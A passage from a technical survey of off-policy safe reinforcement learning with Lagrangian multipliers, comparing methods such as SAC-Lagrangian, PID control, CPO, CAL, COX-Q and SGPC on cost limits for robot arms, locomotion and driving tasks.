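Here η is a step size and *Ĵ<sub>C</sub>* is an estimate of the policy's cost. Implementations compute this estimate in different ways. Honari and colleagues average the cost critic over states from the replay buffer. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) averages the critic over the starting states of episodes, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses the measured cost of recent episodes.

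Averaging expected future cost over all states in the buffer can understate the cost of an episode. Suppose an arm hits the fixture once, halfway through each 100-step episode, and there is no discount. The expected cost from the start of an episode is 1, but the average over all states is only 0.5 because states after the collision have no future cost. A limit of 0.5 on the buffer average would therefore accept an arm that collides in every episode.

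Convergence proofs for this kind of method assume that the multiplier λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that with λ changing this slowly, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, λ starts at 0 or 0.001, so the agent initially optimizes almost entirely for reward.

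### TD3-Lagrangian

With TD3, the entropy terms disappear from the critic target and the actor loss. The actor outputs a single action π(*s*) and takes steps to increase

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\,Q_C(s,\pi(s)).$$

TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics. It adds a little clipped noise to the next action in the critic targets so that neither reward critic overfits to a narrow peak in the value estimate. The cost critic uses the same noisy action as the reward critics, and the multiplier update is unchanged.

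TD3 explores by adding noise to the actor's output while it collects data. Updating λ from the cost of those episodes applies the limit to the noisy behaviour. Updating λ from the cost critic applies the limit to the noise-free policy, and the training episodes may well exceed it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that on-policy methods naturally apply the limit to data collection too, whereas off-policy methods do not.

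### From an episode limit to a discounted limit

The cost critic predicts a discounted sum, but a requirement such as 0.25 collisions per episode is a plain count. Comparing the two directly makes the limit too loose. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts one into the other by assuming that cost is spread evenly over the *N* steps of an episode:

$$d_\gamma=\frac{d}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

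With 150 steps, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.25, this gives a discounted limit of 0.00167 × 77.9, or about 0.13. *Feasible Actor-Critic* drops the γ<sup>*N*</sup> term for long episodes, but doing so at 150 steps would give 0.17, which is 28% too loose.

Late collisions make the conversion inaccurate. A collision at step 140 has a discounted cost of only 0.24, so a policy whose collisions all happen at that step can average 0.53 collisions per episode and still meet the discounted limit of 0.13. If they all happen at step 10, the same limit allows only 0.14. In assembly tasks, contact with a fixture tends to come at the end, when the arm seats the part, so the discounted limit is likely to allow too many collisions. The agent can also reduce its discounted cost by delaying a collision instead of preventing it.

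A simple correction is to update λ from the undiscounted number of collisions in recent episodes. The actor still gives too little weight to late collisions because it relies on the discounted critic, but λ keeps rising until the actual count is within the limit.

### The multiplier cycle

Suppose the agent in the two-route example learns the best policy for each λ before λ changes again. With a step size of 1 and a limit of 0.25, training settles into a cycle.

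| λ | Best route | Collisions per episode | Return | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.95 | Fast | 1 | 10 | 4.70 |
| 4.70 | Slow | 0 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 4.45 | Slow | 0 | 6 | 4.20 |
| 4.20 | Slow | 0 | 6 | 3.95 |

Over the cycle, the agent averages 0.25 collisions and a return of 7, as it does with Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, but no single policy in the table achieves this. One has four times as many collisions as the limit allows. The other three are safer than the limit requires, but their return is one point below the average.

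A smaller step size makes λ vary much less, but the arm still switches between always colliding and never colliding. With a step size of 0.1, for example, λ could cycle through 3.995, 4.07, 4.045 and 4.02. In real training, the actor also takes time to relearn its behaviour after each switch. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that this delay made temporary violations larger than with their own method.

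SAC can avoid the cycle if its temperature is high enough, because its collision rate changes smoothly with λ. At α = 0.2, starting from 3.95 and using the exact collision rate, λ rises to 4.26 and then settles at 4.22, where the arm takes the fast route in a quarter of episodes. At α = 0.05, the same step size is too large and λ keeps oscillating. Unlike a fixed weight, an adjustable multiplier also adapts when the temperature changes. All of this assumes that the actor can represent a random choice between routes, which SAC's usual bell-shaped distribution does badly and TD3's actor cannot do at all.

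### Which checkpoint to deploy

During training, engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and often deploy the last one. In the two-route example, if training stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a one in four chance that the deployed arm will hit the fixture in every episode. The training curve doesn't show this risk, because the cost averaged over recent episodes is 0.25.

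It is safer to freeze several checkpoints, test each one separately, discard those whose cost exceeds the limit, and choose the one with the highest return from the rest. In this example, that selects the slow route, which has a return of 6. To get a return of 7, the engineer would have to keep both a slow and a fast policy and pick one at random for each episode, with a one in four chance of picking the fast one.

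Theory usually guarantees the limit only for such a mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy, and that the policy the robot draws may violate the limit badly. Their method produces a single stochastic policy. It adds an entropy bonus, adjusts the multiplier, and then holds the multiplier fixed while it trains the policy that the engineer will deploy. The entropy bonus is essential because, without it, holding λ at the cycle's average of 4.325 would select the slow route.

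Lu and colleagues prove that the error of the final policy shrinks, but slowly. Among their versions without a full inner training loop, the fastest needs about 11 times as many policy updates to halve the error. The proofs cover finite problems and policies that are linear in a set of features, not the deep networks that robot arms normally use.

### PID control of the multiplier

Even with a smooth trade-off between return and cost, λ tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues explain this by comparing the multiplier to a control system. The ordinary update adds up all past deviations from the limit, which engineers call integral control. While cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks when cost reaches the limit, and this pushes cost well below it. λ then falls for as long as cost stays below the limit, and the process repeats, with λ and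 cost oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart.

PID control (proportional-integral-derivative control) adds two terms that respond faster. If ξ<sub>*k*</sub> is the measured cost minus the limit at update *k*, then

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\big),$$

$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\xi_k),\qquad \Delta_k=\max(0,\,\xi_k-\xi_{k-1}).$$

The proportional term, *K<sub>P</sub>*, responds to the current excess cost and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term, *K<sub>D</sub>*, responds to rising cost, even before cost has reached the limit. This term does not become negative when cost falls, so it never weakens the penalty.

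Suppose the limit is 25, cost has just risen from 20 to 35, and the running sum *I* is now 70. With *K<sub>I</sub>* = 0.05 and both other gains at 0.1, the integral part is 3.5, the proportional part is 1 and the derivative part is 1.5, so λ is 6. If cost then drops to 22, λ drops at once to 3.05. With the integral part alone, λ would have dropped only from 3.5 to 3.35.

Stooke and colleagues tested PID multipliers with on-policy PPO on simulated robots from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

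Other papers found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after much tuning. In its simulated car task, PID lowered the average cost during training from 16.65 to 13.72, but the cost that the worst 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. No multiplier method converged on its Reacher task, which uses a simple simulated arm. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) found in a small test that PID removed the oscillation but led to a return far below the best possible.

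PID control cannot fix the two-route cycle either. It can steer the cost towards 0.25 only if some policy has a cost near 0.25, but a deterministic actor's cost is either 0 or 1.

### CPO's constrained step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) avoids a slowly changing multiplier by putting the limit into every policy update. CPO uses advantages, which measure how much an action increases return or cost compared with the current policy's average. To move from policy π to π′, it solves

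$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A(s,a)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A_C(s,a)\Big]\le d,$$

with a further limit on how far π′ may differ from π. The left side of the constraint is the current cost plus the change that the update should cause.

If the policy in the two-route example can choose a route at random, CPO can lower the probability of the fast route step by step to 0.25 and keep it there, with no cycle if its estimates are exact. In practice, CPO solves a simplified version of the problem based on samples, so its guarantee allows some violation at each update. Its estimates must come from states that the current policy visits, so it is an on-policy method and cannot simply reuse an old replay buffer. Stooke and colleagues also note that each update needs a slow search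 for an acceptable step size, and that plain multiplier methods did as well or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

### Fixed and adjustable multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared adjustable multipliers with well-chosen fixed ones, using PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, none of which involves a robot arm. In four tasks, a simple robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat surface has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, simulated walking and running robots must move forward under a speed limit.

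For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each (250 runs per task), and chose the multiplier that best suited the cost limit. They then trained ten agents per limit with the ordinary update and another ten with a PID update whose derivative gain was zero. The table gives average return and cost over the last 5% of training for the four hazard-avoidance tasks.

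| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ: return / cost | Ordinary update: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
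| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

Across all eight tasks, with two limits each, average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 cases with the ordinary update, 7 with the fixed multiplier and 7 with PID. Many of the violations were small, but PID's cost in the Goal task was almost three times the limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, even within one task. They tried only one set of PID gains, so PID might have done better with more tuning.

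In the speed-limited tasks, the fixed multiplier was a poor way to reach a target cost. With a limit of 25, the average cost was between 0.5 and 6.3, so the multiplier was far stricter than necessary. With a limit of 400, the average cost exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks. The ordinary update came closer to the limit of 25 in all four tasks, with average costs between 22.3 and 27.8.

The effect of the limit on return also varied greatly by task. With the ordinary update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut return from 22.8 to 6.6 in the Goal task but made no real difference in the Circle task. Because a method can look excellent or terrible depending on the limit chosen, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task with several limits.

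These averages also hide violations in individual runs. PID's average cost in the Button task was 24.85, just under the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across seeds was 8.39, so some of the ten agents must have exceeded the limit. Averaging over the end of training can also combine policies from different points in a multiplier cycle. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the real one.

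The study's only off-policy evidence is a preliminary test of SAC-Lagrangian on the Circle task, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. PPO had the better trade-off between return and cost. But the SAC temperature was only 0.00001, so the agent had almost no entropy bonus to smooth its response to the multiplier.

### Robot hands and arms

For manipulation, the better-supported results also come from on-policy methods. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint Franka arm to reach target poses among up to 20 spherical obstacles. PPO with a multiplier violated constraints less often than plain PPO and had a similar return. They tested SAC-Lagrangian only on a path-planning task for a simulated aircraft, where it learned slightly safer behaviour but never learned to collect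 its targets. Each setting had three training runs.

MDPO, Zhou and colleagues' method for dexterous hands, is also on-policy. Each training iteration has two stages, an idea that *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) used earlier. The first stage improves return with a PPO update that ignores cost. The second stage lowers two predicted costs, while a further term keeps the policy close to the result of the first stage.

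Two coefficients set the strength of the correction, one for cumulative cost and one for peak cost, and training adjusts both much like multipliers. The cumulative-cost coefficient rises when the average episode cost is above 31.5, which is 90% of the limit of 35. The peak-cost coefficient rises when the 95th percentile of episode peaks is above the limit of 1, so up to 5% of episodes can exceed that limit by any amount without raising the coefficient. Rapidly rising costs strengthen the correction early, like the derivative term in PID control.

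Zhou and colleagues compared MDPO with three other constrained methods on five ReDMan tasks, using three seeds and adapting each method to handle both limits. They report that MDPO generally kept episode cost below or close to the limit of 35, with few violations at individual steps. Some of the other methods met the cumulative limit but had notable violations at individual steps. Several methods eventually matched MDPO's performance on the two easier tasks, and its lead was clearest on grasping. The paper shows returns and costs only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large MDPO's advantage was or how far above 35 its episode cost went.

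Without the correction for peak cost, the cumulative cost stayed under control but violations at individual steps increased, because brief violations add little to an episode's total. The grasping policy could also carry out the grasp on a physical Tianji arm with a WujiHand, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials or any measured forces.

Off-policy results for arms are scarcer. In 2024, Honari and colleagues tested Meta SAC-Lag on tasks that included a simulated Fetch arm that must push a box without toppling it. Meta SAC-Lag adjusts the cost limit and SAC's temperature as well as the multiplier. After each policy update, it estimates how a small change in either setting would have affected the updated policy, then adjusts the setting accordingly. The comparison methods used fixed limits. RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation) combines reward and penalty into a single value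 for the actor, and RCPO-MetaSAC also tunes the temperature automatically. The table gives the return and the share of training episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | Fixed limit | SAC-Lagrangian | RCPO with SAC | RCPO-MetaSAC | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm pushes a box | 0.5 | −6.6 / 66% | 6.55 / 6% | 7.6 / 0.7% | 7.49 / 0.4% |
| Mobile Franka arm closes a drawer | 0.6 | 2.19 / 69% | −67.20 / 89% | −29.85 / 85% | 63.13 / 20% |
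| Hand turns an egg, with at most 20 N of force | 0.5 | 128.66 / 21% | 121.53 / 23% | 124.99 / 17% | 115.44 / 11% |

Meta SAC-Lag had the fewest violations in all three tasks. But in box pushing, RCPO-MetaSAC did almost as well with a fixed limit, so adjusting the limit cannot account for most of the improvement over SAC-Lagrangian. The starting multiplier may matter more, since it was 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 10 for both versions of RCPO.

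The limits in this table apply to the cost critic's average predicted cost, not to the rate of violations. The critic used a discount factor of 0.6, so when the box was certain to topple two steps later, the predicted cost was 0.36. Averaged over a 50-step episode that ends in a topple, the predicted cost would be about 0.05 at most, a tenth of the limit, so a policy could topple the box in every episode and still satisfy the constraint as the algorithm measured it.

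Meta SAC-Lag sets its limit automatically, which saves tuning, but an engineer who must keep collisions below a stated rate has to set the limit by hand. Honari and colleagues trained Meta SAC-Lag on a physical Kinova Gen3 arm to pour coffee without spilling or colliding, and its results were comparable to those of policies trained in simulation. Plain SAC-Lagrangian has since been used mostly as a baseline, as in ContactRL's handover test.

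## Correcting cost estimates and exploration in off-policy training

If the estimated cost is below the limit while the real cost is above it, the multiplier λ falls and the arm collides more often, even though the update rule is correct. Off-policy agents are prone to this error because the actor is trained to favor actions with low estimated costs, including some whose costs are underestimated.

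### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an arm can approach a fixture in three ways, each of which leads to 0.30 collisions per episode on average. The limit is 0.25, so none of them is acceptable. The cost critic's estimate for each approach is wrong by 0.1, too high or too low with equal probability, and the errors are independent. Each estimate is therefore right on average. But the actor picks the approach with the lowest estimate, which is 0.20 unless all three errors are on the high side. That happens one time in eight, so the average estimate for the chosen approach is

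$$\tfrac78\times0.20+\tfrac18\times0.40=0.225 .$$

This estimate is within the limit, so λ falls even though the arm still averages 0.30 collisions. With ten approaches to choose from, the average estimate drops to almost exactly 0.20.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the error can then grow through the critic's target. The same actor chooses the next action in that target, so the target includes an estimate that is too low, and training passes the error back to the previous step. If the choice of action lowers the estimate by 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.99, the error can build up to almost one collision over a long episode.

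Reward estimates have a similar bias in the other direction, but they remain useful as long as they rank actions correctly. A cost estimate also has to be right in absolute terms, because the multiplier update compares it with *d*. If the critic underestimates the cost of every action by 0.1, the ranking doesn't change, but a policy with a cost of 0.33 appears to have a cost of 0.23.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias by freezing SAC-Lagrangian at intervals during training, running 100 test episodes and comparing their average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On two simulated benchmark tasks, the estimate was far too low and the agent often exceeded the cost limit. The same check works for an arm in simulation. Updating λ from measured collisions solves only part of the problem, because the actor still relies on the critic's estimates of which actions cause collisions.

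### Old data and rare collisions

The replay buffer contains mostly states and actions from older policies. A critic that takes both state and action as input is partly protected from this mismatch because its target uses the current actor's next action, but a critic that takes only the state lacks this protection. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* trains a state-only critic from replay to predict how soon the first cost will occur, so its predictions partly reflect what older policies would have done. This is a deliberate tradeoff, because the buffer preserves examples of unsafe events that become scarce as the policy improves.

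The rarity of costs is a problem in itself. If one stored transition in 1,000 contains a collision, about 77% of batches of 256 transitions contain none, and every recorded cost in those batches is zero. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, the March 2026 paper that introduces the COX-Q method, found that critics underestimated cost early in training on simulated navigation tasks. During the same period, costs exceeded the limit in both training and tests. For tasks with rare costs, the paper describes this underestimation as a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores. One remedy it suggests is prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large prediction errors more often.

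### A floor at zero

The simplest correction uses the fact that costs are never negative. In the SAC-Lagrangian run whose cost critic fell to about −800, when true costs ranged from 0 to 100, the actor was minimising λ*Q<sub>C</sub>*, which has no built-in lower bound. Each drop in the estimate improved the actor's objective, and the critic's target carried the drop back to earlier steps. At λ = 1, the penalty term rewarded the actor as much for a predicted cost of −800 as for 800 points of return.

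A floor at zero stopped this. One way to add it is in the critic's target,

$$y_C=c+\gamma_C\max\big(0,\;\bar Q_C(s',a')\big),$$

with the same floor on the estimate that the actor uses. The floor does nothing for a smaller error such as 0.225 instead of 0.30, because both values are possible. It does suggest a simple diagnostic, which is to log the lowest cost estimate in each batch. A value well below zero is certainly wrong, and finding it requires no test episodes.

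### WCSAC

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic, 2021) replaces the average cost in SAC-Lagrangian with the average over the worst outcomes, the conditional value at risk. Its cost critic predicts a distribution of future costs instead of a single number. In the simpler version, which *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) sets out, the critic learns a mean μ and a variance *v* and treats the distribution as a bell curve. The average over the worst share *q* of outcomes is then

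$$\mu(s,a)+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-q)\big)}{q}\sqrt{v(s,a)},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the worst 10%, the factor in front of the square root is about 1.75. A policy with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 8 therefore has an estimated tail cost of 29, which exceeds a limit of 25 although the mean is well within it.

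The bell curve fits rare, hard impacts poorly. Suppose an arm has a cost of 20 in 5% of episodes and no cost in the rest. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 4.4, so the formula puts the average over the worst 5% of episodes at 10, when it is actually 20. A later version of WCSAC instead learns quantiles, which can describe a distribution of any shape. When it trains the 90% quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the estimate up to a level that only 10% of costs exceed. It then averages the highest quantiles to get the tail cost.

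Using the tail makes the agent more cautious about random outcomes, but the critic's estimate of the tail can itself be wrong. WCSAC also uses this estimate to update the multiplier. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) warns that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty will be too weak. That paper's method uses the agent's actual performance instead.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* recently tested the bell-curve version on four simulated walking and running robots, with three seeds each and a fixed multiplier of 5. It required an average cost of at most 25 over the worst 10% of test episodes. WCSAC met this limit with every seed on the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, but not on Hopper and Walker2d. Because the multiplier was fixed, the experiment tested the tail estimate as a penalty, not the full method.

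### CAL

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, addresses uncertainty in the critic directly. It trains *E* cost critics on the same data from different initial weights, and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$Q_C^{\text{high}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_i Q_C^{\,i}(s,a)+k\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_C^{\,i}(s,a).$$

If four critics estimate 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 collisions, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Adding *k* standard deviations to the mean gives the agent a cost estimate of 0.24 with *k* = 0.5 and 0.34 with *k* = 2, which is over a limit of 0.25. Actions that the critics disagree about therefore get higher cost estimates. But if the buffer contains no collisions near some part of the fixture, all four critics may agree that the area is safe, and adding the standard deviation will not help.

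A high estimate also rules out some policies that are actually safe. CAL tries to recover them with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty near and above the limit. In the actor's update, this amounts to replacing λ with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\mathbb{E}[Q_C^{\text{high}}]-d)\big),$$

where ρ is a fixed coefficient. Suppose λ is 2, ρ is 10 and the limit is 0.25. At an estimated cost of 0.35, the actor's penalty weight rises to 3 at once. At 0.15 it drops to 1, without waiting for λ itself to come down. This works much like the proportional term in PID control. It keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit, so new data comes from a narrower range of behaviour, the critics agree more, and the safety margin shrinks.

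Wu and colleagues tested CAL with six seeds on Safety Gym navigation tasks and on simulated robots that walk or run under a speed limit. They report that CAL had fewer violations during training than WCSAC or SAC with a PID multiplier, and got better results from small amounts of data. Without the margin (*k* = 0), the agent never settled within its cost limit on two tasks in which a point robot or a car must press buttons among hazards. Without the squared penalty (ρ = 0), its costs and returns oscillated badly.

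The margin may matter less in practice than CAL's name suggests. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* ran CAL on ten locomotion and navigation tasks, starting from its published settings, and used *k* = 0 on nine of them. With no margin on those nine tasks, any advantage over SAC-Lagrangian had to come from other parts of the method.

### Exploring with the cost critic

Better estimates do not by themselves make data collection safe, because SAC still samples its actions without regard to cost.

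An early remedy was to let the cost critic choose among the samples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, sampled several actions from the actor at each step and executed the one with the lowest estimated cost. This is again a choice of the lowest noisy estimate, and it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Their critic loss works against that bias with an extra term,

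$$\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\big),$$

which lowers the estimates for actions in the buffer and raises them for actions the current actor would take. In training runs on two tasks where a point robot or a car drives to goals among hazards, the agent had fewer violations than most of the methods it was compared with. WCSAC was about as safe but earned much less reward.

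Too much caution can also stop an agent from finding a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a low average cost but occasionally a very high one, and the long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considers only average cost took the short path. WCSAC took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and never explored it enough to correct the estimate.

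Their method, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), keeps the cautious policy but collects data with a second one. At each step, the second policy shifts the mean action towards higher values of

$$Q_R^{\text{high}}(s,a)-\bar\lambda\,Q_C^{\text{low}}(s,a).$$

The first term is the average of the reward critics plus a multiple of their disagreement. The second is a tail cost calculated after subtracting a multiple of the cost critics' disagreement from each quantile. The weight on cost rises when the tail cost is above the limit and falls when it is below the limit. For the four cost estimates in the CAL example, subtracting twice the standard deviation gives 0.06 instead of 0.34. ORAC therefore tries uncertain actions during data collection that CAL would train its actor to avoid.

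ORAC found the long path through the maze, and McCarthy and colleagues report that it balanced reward and cost better than WCSAC on two point-robot navigation tasks and a building energy simulation. The method does not guarantee that costs stay within the limit during data collection. On an arm, the critics' estimates are likely to differ most at positions close to the fixture, so this kind of exploration would send the arm there.

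### COX-Q

COX-Q combines more conservative cost estimates with exploration that accounts for the cost limit. It pools the quantiles from all its cost critics, sorts them and discards the lowest few. Suppose one critic predicts costs of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and another predicts 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Discarding the two lowest of these ten values raises the average from 0.25 to 0.31. For reward, COX-Q discards the highest quantiles instead.

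The exploration rule first sets the direction in which to shift the mean action. If the estimated cost is within the limit, the direction depends only on the reward. If the estimated cost is above the limit, the rule combines reward and cost, then removes any part of the shift that would raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward. This prevents a strong reward signal from drawing the agent further into danger.

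The next step is to decide how far to go. If *m* is the predicted rise in cost per unit of shift and η the longest shift allowed, then for positive *m* the length is

$$\eta^*=\min\Big(\eta,\;\max\Big(0,\frac{d-Q_C}{m}\Big)\Big).$$

With a limit of 0.25, an estimated cost of 0.19 and *m* = 0.3, a full shift of 0.5 would raise the estimated cost to 0.34. COX-Q shortens the shift to 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, which raises the estimated cost only to the limit. A shift that lowers the estimated cost keeps its full length. COX-Q also reduces the maximum η when the cost of recently collected data is above the limit.

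The rule is only as accurate as the critic. If the true cost is 0.19 but the critic estimates 0.09, the formula allows a shift of up to 0.53. The agent then takes the full shift of 0.5 and reaches a true cost of 0.34, the same as it would with no limit on exploration.

The COX-Q paper reports training and test costs separately. Its experiments on four simulated walking and running robots used ten seeds and a cost limit of 5. Training cost stayed near or below the limit, and test cost soon fell almost to zero. An exploration rule like ORAC's led to higher training costs in the same experiments.

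On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q violated the limit early on, but its training and test costs both ended below it. COX-Q used a tail estimate like WCSAC's instead of discarding quantiles, because discarding them can suppress learning when rewards and costs are rare. The exploration rule made little difference, since reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of steps early in training.

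The third set of tests used a driving simulator in which each crash had a cost of 10. ORAC used the same critics as COX-Q, so comparing the two shows the effect of their exploration methods. The table gives the number of collisions and departures from the road during training and in 2,000 test episodes.

| Driving task | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 / 196 | 1,544 / 193 | 3,215 / 100 | 1,665 / 103 |
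| Intersection | 1,755 / 35 | 739 / 24 | 3,589 / 19 | 1,123 / 14 |
| T-junction | 1,965 / 57 | 1,675 / 36 | 3,837 / 33 | 1,794 / 21 |

CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three tasks, while COX-Q did best in two of the three tests. ORAC was slightly safer than COX-Q in the overtaking test, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 887 episodes, compared with none for COX-Q. During training, ORAC had about two to three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q. Each method was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

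None of these agents met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. Without discounting, that limit allows one crash in 1,000 episodes, or two in the whole test, and COX-Q had between 14 and 103. The limit was deliberately set this low so that the car would nearly always exceed it and reward and cost would often conflict. The results therefore show which method reduces crashes most, but not whether COX-Q can stay within a limit in traffic.

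### SGPC

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, leave exploration alone and change how the actor learns. The name stands for safety-guiding policy constraint, and the method is an addition to SAC-Lagrangian or TD3-Lagrangian. For each state in a batch, it takes the actor's action *a*, samples a number of small random corrections Δ, and picks the one with the lowest value of

$$\lambda_g\lVert\Delta\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a+\Delta)-\hat g-d\big).$$

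The first term keeps the correction small, and the second measures how far the estimated cost is above the limit. The options always include making no correction. The actor's loss combines the usual SAC or TD3 loss with a version that evaluates the corrected action and pulls the actor towards it.

A second multiplier, μ, sets the strength of that pull. It rises whenever the method finds a useful correction and otherwise stays the same. Unlike λ, it does not fall once the estimated cost is below the limit, so the pull returns at full strength if the estimated cost exceeds the limit again.

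The term *ĝ* corrects for a critic whose estimates are too high or too low overall. It is the critic's average estimate over a batch minus the measured average cost of recent episodes. If the critic's estimates are 0.1 too low, *ĝ* is −0.1, and subtracting it raises them by 0.1. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the batch contains states from all parts of an episode, while the measured cost covers whole episodes. In the earlier example of an arm that hits the fixture halfway through every episode, the buffer average was 0.5 and the true cost was 1, so the correction would add 0.5 to estimates that were already right. This favors safety but may make the policy too cautious.

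Liu and colleagues trained agents with five seeds and ran 100 test episodes for each. The table shows average test return and cost for six of the eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In the first three tasks, a point robot or a car reaches goals or presses buttons among hazards. In the others, a robot walks, runs or hops under a speed limit.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with SGPC |
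|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |

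Both SGPC agents kept their average cost within the limit on all eight tasks, and also on four tasks with stricter limits of 15 and 5. On Hopper with a limit of 5, TD3-Lagrangian had an average cost of 390, while TD3 with SGPC had a cost of 0.5 and a slightly higher return.

On the navigation tasks, the SGPC agents incurred only about a third to three fifths of the cost that the limit allowed, sometimes with a lower return. This may be partly because the multiplier never falls. Costs also varied widely between episodes. On PointGoal1, SAC with SGPC had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes probably exceeded the limit of 25.

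These figures are for policies after training. SGPC does not change the actions the robot takes while collecting data, so it can reduce cost during training only indirectly, as the actor improves.

### What would change on an arm

These methods have been tested mainly in locomotion, navigation and driving. The papers on CAL, ORAC, COX-Q and SGPC do not test them on a robot arm. The closest task to manipulation is one of COX-Q's navigation tasks, in which a small mobile robot pushes a box. Honari and colleagues used a cautious cost estimate, the higher of two critics' estimates, on robot arms. But their method also adjusted the limit and the temperature, so their results don't show how much the cautious estimate helped.

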